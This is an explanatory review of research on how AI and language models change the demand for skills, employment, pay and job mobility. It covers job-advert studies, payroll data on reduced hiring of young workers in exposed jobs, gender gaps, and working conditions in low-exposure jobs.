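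If a chatbot halves the time each of them needs for their weaker task but doesn't help with the stronger one, each can do both tasks alone in two and a half hours. That is five hours in total, while trading still takes six, so they are better off working separately and their skill at coordinating is worth less. If the chatbot instead halved the time for the task each is already good at, trading would save three hours, and coordinating would be worth more. Deming's argument therefore applies to language models only if people still have good reasons to depend on one another when they use AI.

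### Linked tasks and expert tasks

Two recent theories explain when automating one task raises the value of the rest. Neither relies on social skills in particular.

*O-Ring Automation* (2026), by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, models a job as a set of linked tasks whose qualities multiply instead of adding up, so a failure at one task spoils the whole job. The name comes from the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks.

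Suppose a consultant has eight hours to split between analysis and work with the client. The quality of each task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the number of hours spent on it divided by eight, and the quality of the project is the product of the two. Four hours on each task gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If software does the analysis at a quality of 0.4, the consultant can spend all eight hours on the client. The project's quality then rises to 0.4 × 1, or 0.4, even though the software's analysis is slightly worse than the consultant's.

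Automating the analysis also makes the client work harder to automate. Software could have matched the consultant's original client work at a quality of 0.5, but now it has to reach 1. Pay can rise when AI takes over part of a job, because the worker's remaining work adds more value. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks are linked, because the scores add up tasks as if they were independent.

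This protection has limits, because a client might accept a worse project done without a consultant if it cost a tenth as much. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once, so a job that AI has made more valuable for years could change suddenly.

In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that AI's effect on a job depends on whether it removes the expert tasks or the simpler ones. If automation removes the simpler tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, which lowers pay but can raise employment. Earlier computers had both effects. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, and their pay fell while their numbers rose.

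AI could raise or lower the expertise that jobs at the consulting firm require. If it takes over number-crunching that any graduate could do and leaves advice that takes years to learn, the job requires more expertise. If the analysis was the hard part and the meetings only present the results, the firm can hire lower-paid people to hold them. Meetings have low exposure in both cases. "Demand" for a skill can mean the number of people employers want or the pay they offer, and the two can move in opposite directions.

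### What employers asked for before ChatGPT

Job adverts are the main evidence on demand for skills, because they list the skills employers want. Green's *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* (2024) uses online vacancies in ten OECD countries, including the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. It excludes vacancies for people who develop or maintain AI systems, and measures exposure with the ability-based index of Felten and colleagues. About a third of vacancies were in highly exposed occupations.

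In those occupations, employers asked for a management skill in 72% of vacancies, a business skill such as clerical work or customer support in 67%, and a social skill in more than half. Over the previous decade, demand had grown by more than five percentage points for management and business skills and by more than six for social skills.

These increases are poor evidence of AI's effect, since demand for the same skills also grew in less exposed occupations. The general move towards office and digital work could explain both. Green therefore compared workplaces of similar size in the same industry whose jobs differed in exposure. In the more exposed workplaces, the share of vacancies listing management, business, digital and cognitive skills fell by over three percentage points relative to the others. The share fell by less for emotional and communication skills, and rose for skills related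 to production and physical work.

The fall is small. The average workplace posts about 20 vacancies, and roughly one fewer of them asks for such a skill. The fall is also relative. A highly exposed workplace may well have asked for management skills more often than it did ten years before, but with a smaller increase than its neighbours had.

The result for social skills was different in Canada. Green (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in Canada*, found that demand for social and language skills rose in more exposed workplaces, while demand for business, management and digital skills fell. This roughly matches the consulting example, in which demand would fall for the work AI does and rise for the work with people.

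Both studies cover an earlier generation of AI. The ten-country study runs from 2012–13 to 2021–22 for the English-speaking countries and from 2018–19 to 2021–22 for the rest, so it ends before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The AI in these workplaces could sort, predict and recognise, but it couldn't draft a budget memo or reply to a customer as current models can. Green's results are best read as historical evidence that employers had begun to ask less often for exposed office skills before language models were widely available.

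### Job adverts in Europe

In *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026) analysed 75 million job adverts posted in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg between September 2018 and December 2023. They used a language model to extract skills from the adverts and a separate program to sort the skills into eight groups. Social skills, such as communication and teamwork, appear in about 87% of adverts, compared with 28% for data skills and 4% for prediction skills, such as credit scoring.

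They then scored each skill group for exposure. Prediction and data skills are the most exposed of the named groups, and social and leadership skills are the least. Employers in exposed occupations asked for prediction and data skills more often, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure lowered demand for a skill. The table shows the estimated change per year within an occupation when its exposure rose by the average amount.

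| Skill group | Change in demand per year |
|---|---|
| AI | +13.2% |
| Prediction | +8.6% |
| Data | +2.5% |
| Judgment, decision-making, leadership | No clear change |
| Social | −2.5% |

Feimi and colleagues found that employers increasingly ask for analytic skills together with judgement, decision-making and leadership, and that this combination replaces social skills in adverts for the same occupation.

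Demand for social skills still grew overall, because exposed occupations posted about 9% more adverts a year than they otherwise would have, which more than made up for the smaller share asking for social skills. Together, the two estimates imply that the number of adverts asking for social skills grew by roughly 6% a year (1.09 × 0.975 ≈ 1.06). This is the productivity effect from the consulting example, except that growth in the number of jobs raises demand for every skill, including the exposed ones.

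Only the last 13 months of these data come after ChatGPT's launch, so like Green's they mostly concern older AI.

### Adverts that mention generative AI

*How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of language models. It uses nearly seven million job adverts that 595 American public companies posted between January 2022 and December 2024. A role, such as "DevOps engineer", counted as a generative-AI role if at least one advert for it after ChatGPT's launch mentioned a term like "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineer". Gulati and colleagues then compared changes in the skills listed for these roles with changes for other roles at the same companies.

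Their measure of demand is a skill's share of everything the advert lists:

relative demand = number of skills of that kind ÷ total number of skills listed

A skill's share can fall because AI makes a task easy enough that the employer stops asking for the skill, or because AI removes the task altogether. Both reduce the numerator. The share also falls if the employer adds other skills to the list, even if the job needs the original skill as much as before.

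After ChatGPT's launch, the share of social skills in generative-AI roles fell by 3.4% compared with other roles, while the share of cognitive skills showed no detectable change. The share of social skills fell because employers listed more skills overall, mainly in finance, human resources and law, while the number of social skills hardly changed. The fall is also small in absolute terms, from about 33 to about 32 of every thousand skills listed in these adverts.

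The extra skills went mostly to people outside finance, human resources and legal jobs, and to non-managers. Gulati and colleagues think these workers now use AI for administrative tasks they once passed to specialists. An engineer might draft a supplier contract with a chatbot instead of asking the legal department. The same thing happens to Ana and Ben when the chatbot helps with their weaker tasks. This goes against Deming's mechanism, because people who can do more alone have less need to coordinate.

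The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the fall itself. An employer might instead add legal skills because the engineer now deals with the lawyers more often. Gulati and colleagues argue that if this were so, managers would show the biggest increase because they coordinate most, and they show none. But the estimates are imprecise enough that the difference between managers and non-managers could be due to chance, as could the difference between people inside and outside the administrative departments. The researchers also did not observe how the workers spent their time.

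It is also unclear how much the adverts show about AI. Fewer than one in 200 mention generative AI, yet a role counts as using it if even one company's advert for that role mentions it. More than half of the generative-AI roles are in computing and mathematics, although the main result holds without those jobs.

### Changes in O*NET's own ratings

Job adverts show what employers say they want from new staff, while O*NET's ratings show what existing jobs need and can be tracked over a longer period. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, tracked about 120 skills, abilities and areas of knowledge in each occupation from 2011 to 2025. They multiplied each one's level by its importance to measure how much of it the job requires. To measure exposure, they matched O*NET's definitions with the descriptions of 383 tests of AI models, then used the models'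 scores. As a check, they counted AI publications on each skill, ability or area of knowledge.

Within an occupation, the more exposed requirements rose relative to the less exposed ones, by about half a percentage point for a quarter-point difference in exposure on a scale from 0 to 1. Between occupations, however, total requirements fell where exposure was higher, by about 3.5 points for a quarter-point difference on the test-based measure and 6.5 on the publication-based one. Cantarella and colleagues conclude that AI makes jobs more specialised, with higher demands on fewer capabilities.

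Requirements fell for most capabilities over the period, so the relative rise in the first result can mean that requirements for an exposed skill fell less than for others. The result also weakens a great deal when Cantarella and colleagues use O*NET's level ratings without multiplying them by importance, and it disappears on the publication measure. This suggests that AI-exposed skills became more important to jobs but not much more advanced.

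"Narrower" is an interpretation too. A lower total could mean that a job needs fewer skills, or slightly less of all of them. The fall is not statistically significant for O*NET's skills alone, without abilities and knowledge.

Timing is the larger problem. The test scores cover 2023 to 2025, but the changes in requirements start in 2011, and O*NET updates its ratings for an occupation only every few years. Much of the change must have happened before language models were in use. The publication count covers earlier years, but it oddly ranks stamina as the most exposed capability and negotiation among the least exposed. The study is better evidence that analytic jobs were already changing than that language models caused the change.

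### What employers report

The OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers for *The employment impact of AI*, published on 1 December 2026. Few employers said that AI had played a major role in cutting staff, but early-career and low-skilled workers appear to face more risk.

Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the results, reports that 39% of employers that use AI had added staff in the past year. Another 11% had cut staff, compared with 12% of employers that don't use AI. Of the employers that use AI, 71% expect it to make no difference to their staff numbers in the coming year.

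This looks like the consulting firm with 80 projects or more. But growing companies may be more willing to buy AI, in which case growth would lead to adoption, not the reverse. The figures also count jobs, which makes them weak evidence about skills, because a company could replace analysts with salespeople without changing its headcount.

The first round of the surveys, in 2022, addressed skills more directly. It covered manufacturing and finance, where more than half of the employers that had adopted AI said it had increased their need for highly educated workers, according to the OECD. Highly educated people do much of the most exposed work, so these employers saw AI as a complement to them. Their answers concerned older AI and were impressions rather than hiring records.

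### Why the results conflict

The advert studies agree that employers haven't abandoned exposed skills, but they disagree about which skills gained and which lost.

| Study | Period | Analytic and office skills | Social skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, ten countries | To 2021–22 | Small fall in more exposed workplaces | Smaller fall for emotional and communication skills |
| Green, Canada | Mostly before ChatGPT | Fall for business, management and digital skills | Rise |
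| Feimi and colleagues | 2018–23 | Rise for data and prediction, no change for judgement | Fall within occupations, rise in total |
| Gulati and colleagues | 2022–24 | No change for cognitive skills | Fall as a share, no change in number |

The findings conflict partly because the studies cover different jobs. Green left out vacancies for people who build or maintain AI, and found that demand for digital and cognitive skills weakened. Feimi and colleagues included them, and found that demand for data and prediction skills grew. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system needs fewer people to assess loans by hand but may need more to run the system, and adverts for both jobs mention analysis. AI can therefore substitute for the analytic skills of some workers and complement those of others.

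The studies also define social skills differently. Gulati and colleagues searched for the terms collaboration, communication, negotiation, presentation and teamwork, which leaves out most of O*NET's social skills, including persuasion, instructing and service orientation. Green treats social, emotional and communication skills as separate groups. Only the broadest of these definitions would include a nurse's skill with a frightened patient.

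The largest source of disagreement is probably the difference between a skill's share of an advert and its share of the job. Suppose the consulting firm used to list ten skills in its adverts, two of them social. With AI, client meetings go from half of a consultant's week to two-thirds, and the firm adds budgeting and contract law to the list because consultants can now handle those themselves. Social skills fall from 20% of the list to 17%, although the job has become more social. The fall that Gulati and colleagues found could have happened this way, or because people now talk to each other less at work, and only records of working time could show which.

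Adverts are a particularly imprecise measure of demand for social skills because 87% of them already mention these skills. That share has little room to rise, even if employers come to value the skills much more. Stronger demand would be more likely to show up in pay, which none of these advert studies measures.

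## Which workers are most affected

Receptionists have high exposure scores, but only 8% of them told Bick and colleagues that they use generative AI at work. Whether they count as affected depends on the definition. "Affected" can mean that a job contains tasks a model could speed up, that a worker uses AI, or that a worker's pay or chance of employment has changed, and different workers meet each definition.

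### Whose jobs are exposed

O*NET sorts occupations into five levels by the education, experience and training a new worker needs. Eloundou and colleagues calculated the share of workers at each level in jobs with more than half their tasks exposed.

| Preparation level | Example | Workers in jobs with over half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or none) | Dishwasher | 0% |
| 2 (some) | Bank teller | 6% |
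| 3 (medium) | Electrician | 11% |
| 4 (considerable) | Graphic designer | 35% |
| 5 (extensive) | Lawyer | 26% |

In 2026, Wan and colleagues found the same pattern with both their simulation and the updated rubric. Average exposure rises up to preparation level 4, then levels off or falls at level 5. The dip probably comes from jobs such as surgeon, which take many years to learn and involve a lot of manual work. Some lower-level jobs are exceptions to the averages, such as customer service representatives, who need only level 2 preparation but whose tasks are mostly highly exposed.

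Kochhar's 2023 analysis for the Pew Research Center also links exposure to education. Among workers aged 25 and over, 7% of those with a bachelor's degree were in the least exposed jobs, compared with half of those who hadn't finished high school. The most exposed jobs employed 14.6 million women and nearly 13 million men. Among workers aged 16 to 24, 37% were in the least exposed jobs and 12% in the most exposed, probably because many of them were waiting tables or stocking shelves.

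In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the government's employment projections, published its own AI exposure categories. It combined five existing sources to grade each occupation low, moderate, high or very high. Three of the sources estimate what AI could do, and two record what people use Claude and Copilot for. According to the technology news site TechInformed, 206 occupations are graded very high.

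The grades are relative, so a job graded "low" may still have many tasks that AI could speed up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) that the three theoretical sources assume AI no better than that of mid-2023. It adds that all five sources treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks or abilities, which ignores bottlenecks, and that a grade does not estimate how many workers AI will replace.

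Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top category, but the bureau expects the first occupation to shrink and the second to grow between 2025 and 2035.

| Occupation or group | Projected change in employment, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | −34% |
| Data entry keyers | −26% |
| Customer service representatives | −5% |
| All office and administrative support | −4% |
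| Web developers | Nearly +4% |
| All computer and mathematical jobs | +7% |
| Data scientists | +35% |

Language models are only part of the reason for the declines. The bureau also cites optical character recognition and mobile data capture for data entry, and people in other jobs doing their own typing.

Erik Vasilauskas and Mike Horrigan found a similar split in a study described in the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work*. They matched the 16 activities that Pew rates as highly exposed with the bureau's earlier projections, for 2023 to 2033. Among the exposed occupations, accountants, engineers and information security analysts are projected to grow, while payroll clerks and data entry workers are projected to shrink. The projections come from economists who already had a view about which jobs AI would replace, so they can't be used to test whether exposure leads to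 job losses.

If "affected" means using AI, computing workers, professional workers and chief executives are much more affected than clerical workers, according to the survey by Bick and colleagues.

### Fewer young people hired

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied changes in employment using records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by their GPT-4 beta scores.

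Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier.

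Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% in the whole sample, so there is no sign of mass job losses. Total employment of young workers fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones.

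The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer newcomers. Workers have left or lost their jobs less often since 2022, and among young workers this rate has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The people most affected are therefore those who would have got an exposed job but didn't. The other two meanings of "most affected" leave them out, because an exposure score describes a job that someone already has, and a survey of AI use at work doesn't reach people who were never hired.

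Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI in them. Anthropic sorts Claude conversations into those where the model does a task for the user and those where it works alongside the user. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on having the model do the task. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and under 1 point for people over 40. Working alongside the model had no clear link with young workers' employment and a small positive link for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard these results as their most direct evidence about how AI might be causing the pattern, although Claude itself classified the conversations.

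The study has some serious weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. One is that exposed jobs employ more graduates, and young graduates may have been hurt by something else, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. In the researchers' main comparison, the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 points worse than the least exposed. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. But if AI is good at replacing the knowledge people learn at college, this adjustment also removes some of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range.

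Another possible explanation is that exposed jobs were already on a different path. Young people's employment in these jobs, relative to the least exposed jobs, rose about 13 points during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall could be the end of a temporary boom. The other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 level, and the decline continued for more than three years after the pandemic gains were gone.

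The result is also much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and could have been zero. The comparable gap was 13.2 points in the ADP sample, which has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole. There is fairly good evidence that hiring of young people has weakened more in exposed jobs, but 19% is probably too high for the whole United States, and nobody knows how much of it AI caused.

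The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be behind the weak job market for young Americans. Its reasoning is that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people with and without degrees, though graduates are much more likely to work in exposed jobs. This argument works only if AI hardly affects young people without degrees, but many of them are receptionists or customer service representatives. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, in occupations with few graduates, employment of workers up to about age 30 fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. The institute's figures are better evidence that something else is hurting young workers as well.

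*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes an apparent slowdown in young people's employment. It concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect, because firms have adopted AI only modestly and too little time has passed. The first redundancies that firms attribute to AI are mainly in finance and IT, though some firms cite AI to justify cuts they are making for other reasons.

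### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted base salaries moved similarly in more and less exposed jobs. Averages can be misleading, though, because they change when the mix of workers changes. If a firm has five juniors on $50,000 and five seniors on $100,000, the average salary is $75,000. If three juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $86,000 without anyone getting a raise.

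The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Salaries of those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting salaries for young people had no obvious link with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions, shares and tips, so employers could have cut pay in ways the study can't detect.

Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, with lower pay and no detectable change in employment. They compared occupations with heavy Claude use to other occupations before and after 2023, covering 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found a 6.7% decline in what they call real wage growth. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners had no significant change.

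The 6.7% seems to refer to the level of pay, not its growth rate. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 each, or 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000. A 6.7% cut in a typical annual raise would cost a worker far less.

Read that way, the figure for service workers would mean they lost almost a quarter of their pay within about two years, which is hard to believe as an effect of AI alone. Restaurants and warehouses raised pay sharply after the pandemic to attract staff. If those were among the comparison jobs, service workers in exposed jobs would look worse off even if AI had no effect. The ADP study tracks individual workers, so it is the better guide for salaried staff, but it is less useful for people who depend on tips or overtime.

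### Men and women

Women are more likely than men to work in jobs exposed to AI. In October 2026, the Pew Research Center reported that men have also had more job growth than women in these occupations. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to compare 2017 to 2019 with January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years. It scores 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 by how much of their important work generative AI could do or help with.

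The table shows the change in employment that goes with each extra point of exposure, as reported in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026).

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

The divide is among people without a four-year degree, and the figures for graduates are small enough to be chance. Home health aides score 1.14 for AI exposure and bank tellers 1.64, according to a local news report, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026). Among women who left education after high school, that half-point gap would correspond to employment growth about 5 percentage points lower for tellers than for aides.

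The gains for men without degrees affect few of them, because most work in low-exposure jobs such as truck driving and construction. The losses affect many more women, who often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. Pew found that total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 9%, which agrees with the payroll study's finding that exposed occupations as a whole are not shrinking.

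The Pew analysis doesn't establish that AI caused these changes. The pandemic fell between the two periods and changed office, retail and care work. The number of workers with degrees has also been growing, and employers may have been filling clerical jobs with graduates, which would reduce the number of women without degrees in those jobs even without AI. But that doesn't explain why men without degrees gained.

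The ADP records give a different picture of young workers. Fortune (2026) reports that women are twice as likely as men to work in high-exposure jobs, and that young women's employment has grown more slowly than young men's. But the gap in growth is about the same in the least exposed jobs as in the most exposed ones, which suggests that something other than AI is causing it. This result and Pew's can both be right, because Pew covers all ages and goes back to 2017. Anyone arguing that AI is hurting women's employment more than men's would have to explain why the gap is no wider in exposed jobs among young workers, the one group whose hiring has clearly weakened in those jobs.

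### Whether social skills protect a worker

A job that depends on social skills might be safer because it is less exposed to AI, as most care work is, or because customers and colleagues want to deal with a person even when the job is exposed. The second reason is harder to test because it requires comparing jobs with the same exposure but different amounts of personal contact.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated each occupation on how much it relies on tacit knowledge, using its requirements for experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching others and resolving conflicts. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with high ratings, even after adjusting for education. But the ratings also include mechanical knowledge, so they are only a rough measure of social skills. The faster growth was also among workers who already had experience, so it doesn't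 show that social skills help graduates looking for a first job.

Another part of the same study suggests that personal contact alone isn't enough to protect workers. Among occupations that people can't do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in the more exposed ones, as it did among jobs that people can do remotely. The highly exposed ones in this group include bank tellers and receptionists, who meet customers all day, and also filing and bookkeeping clerks, who mostly don't. The researchers did not report tellers and clerks separately in this comparison, so tellers may have done better than the average.

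The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 141,800 fewer customer service representatives by 2035, partly because computers will handle more of the conversations. For now, social skills seem to help workers mainly by helping them get senior jobs or jobs with low exposure. There is little evidence that these skills protect a junior employee who otherwise works mostly with text.

### Who can move to other work

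Losing an exposed job matters less for workers who can move to another one. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. These are rough estimates, because they come from a scenario by the consultancy McKinsey that covers robots and other trends as well as language models.

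Clerical workers are in the most difficult position. In the McKinsey scenario, more than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, mostly office support, sales and transport. About 60% of the growing employment is in the higher-paid two-fifths, with much of the increase in healthcare, construction and management. Roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A payroll clerk who reads and writes well has many of the basic skills a nurse needs, but can't work as a nurse without a licence. The jobs a clerk could start next month, such as home health aide, involve quite different work.

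Junior analysts are exposed at least as much, and hiring looks worst for their age group in the payroll data. Their occupations may still grow, as the projections for accountants and data scientists suggest, because a firm can expand by hiring experienced people from elsewhere. If every firm does this, fewer people will gain that experience, and a shortage of experienced workers would appear some years later.

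Young graduates have more options than clerks. According to the Economic Policy Institute, 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. But moving to a job with low exposure may mean giving up the advantage of a degree. In the ADP study, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

Managers have high exposure scores (financial managers get 3.20 out of 3.5 on Pew's scale), but the employment evidence gives them little reason to worry so far. Most have years of experience, and experienced workers in exposed jobs have done about as well as those in other jobs. McKinsey also expects growth in management. The people at risk are those who hoped to work their way up to management from junior jobs that firms no longer fill.

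Care workers have low exposure scores and work in a growing field, so they rarely need to leave it because of AI. An aide who wants better pay can train as a nurse, but credentials are a barrier for care workers too, and people on low pay often lack the time and money for training.

### Conditions in low-exposure jobs

A job that AI can't do much of isn't necessarily a good job. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) compared AI exposure scores with O*NET's ratings of working conditions in 754 American occupations. The 21 ratings cover hazards, protective equipment, outdoor work, unpleasant surroundings, repetitive work, and how little say workers have over their tasks and priorities.

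Occupations with higher exposure have better working conditions. When Yu compares occupations within the same broad family, one standard deviation more exposure on the GPT-4 beta score goes with 0.35 standard deviations less hardship. Much of this is because exposed jobs are less physical. When Yu controls for physical demands, required preparation and pay, the link shrinks to about 0.10 and could be zero. The link also shrinks with the ability-based index of Felten and colleagues, but doesn't disappear.

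The unadjusted comparison is the useful one for someone choosing a job, because the physical demands are part of the job. Yu counts 286 occupations with worse conditions than the typical occupation and no more than typical exposure on both measures. They account for 41 million jobs, nearly a third of employment in the sample, and their typical pay is $45,720 a year. They include nursing assistants, housekeeping cleaners, restaurant cooks, construction labourers and heavy truck drivers.

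The hardships differ from job to job. Construction labourers score worst on surroundings, such as working outdoors. Cleaners have slightly fewer hazards than average and much better surroundings, but their work is repetitive and they have little control over it. Overall, on the GPT-4 scores, exposed jobs clearly give workers more control over what they do, while the link between exposure and repetitive work is weak enough to be due to chance.

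Yu's ratings leave out emotional strain, irregular shifts and job security, so they probably understate the hardship of care work, where an aide may spend the day with people who are dying or confused. They also leave out what workers value. Some nursing assistants would choose their work over a desk job at an insurance company because of the contact with patients.

Jobs with low exposure to language models can still be exposed to robots. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) scored 774 occupations by how closely the abilities they need match 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. Jobs with lower pay and lower educational requirements are more exposed to robots, the opposite of the pattern for language models. Sewing machine operators rank second in exposure and heavy truck drivers seventh, while telemarketers are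 third from the bottom.

Sartor and colleagues describe these scores as an upper limit on what robots could affect. The scores don't account for the cost of the machines, safety rules or whether today's robots work well enough, and no robot on sale can replace a nursing assistant. Still, a truck driver has more reason to follow progress in robotics than in chatbots.
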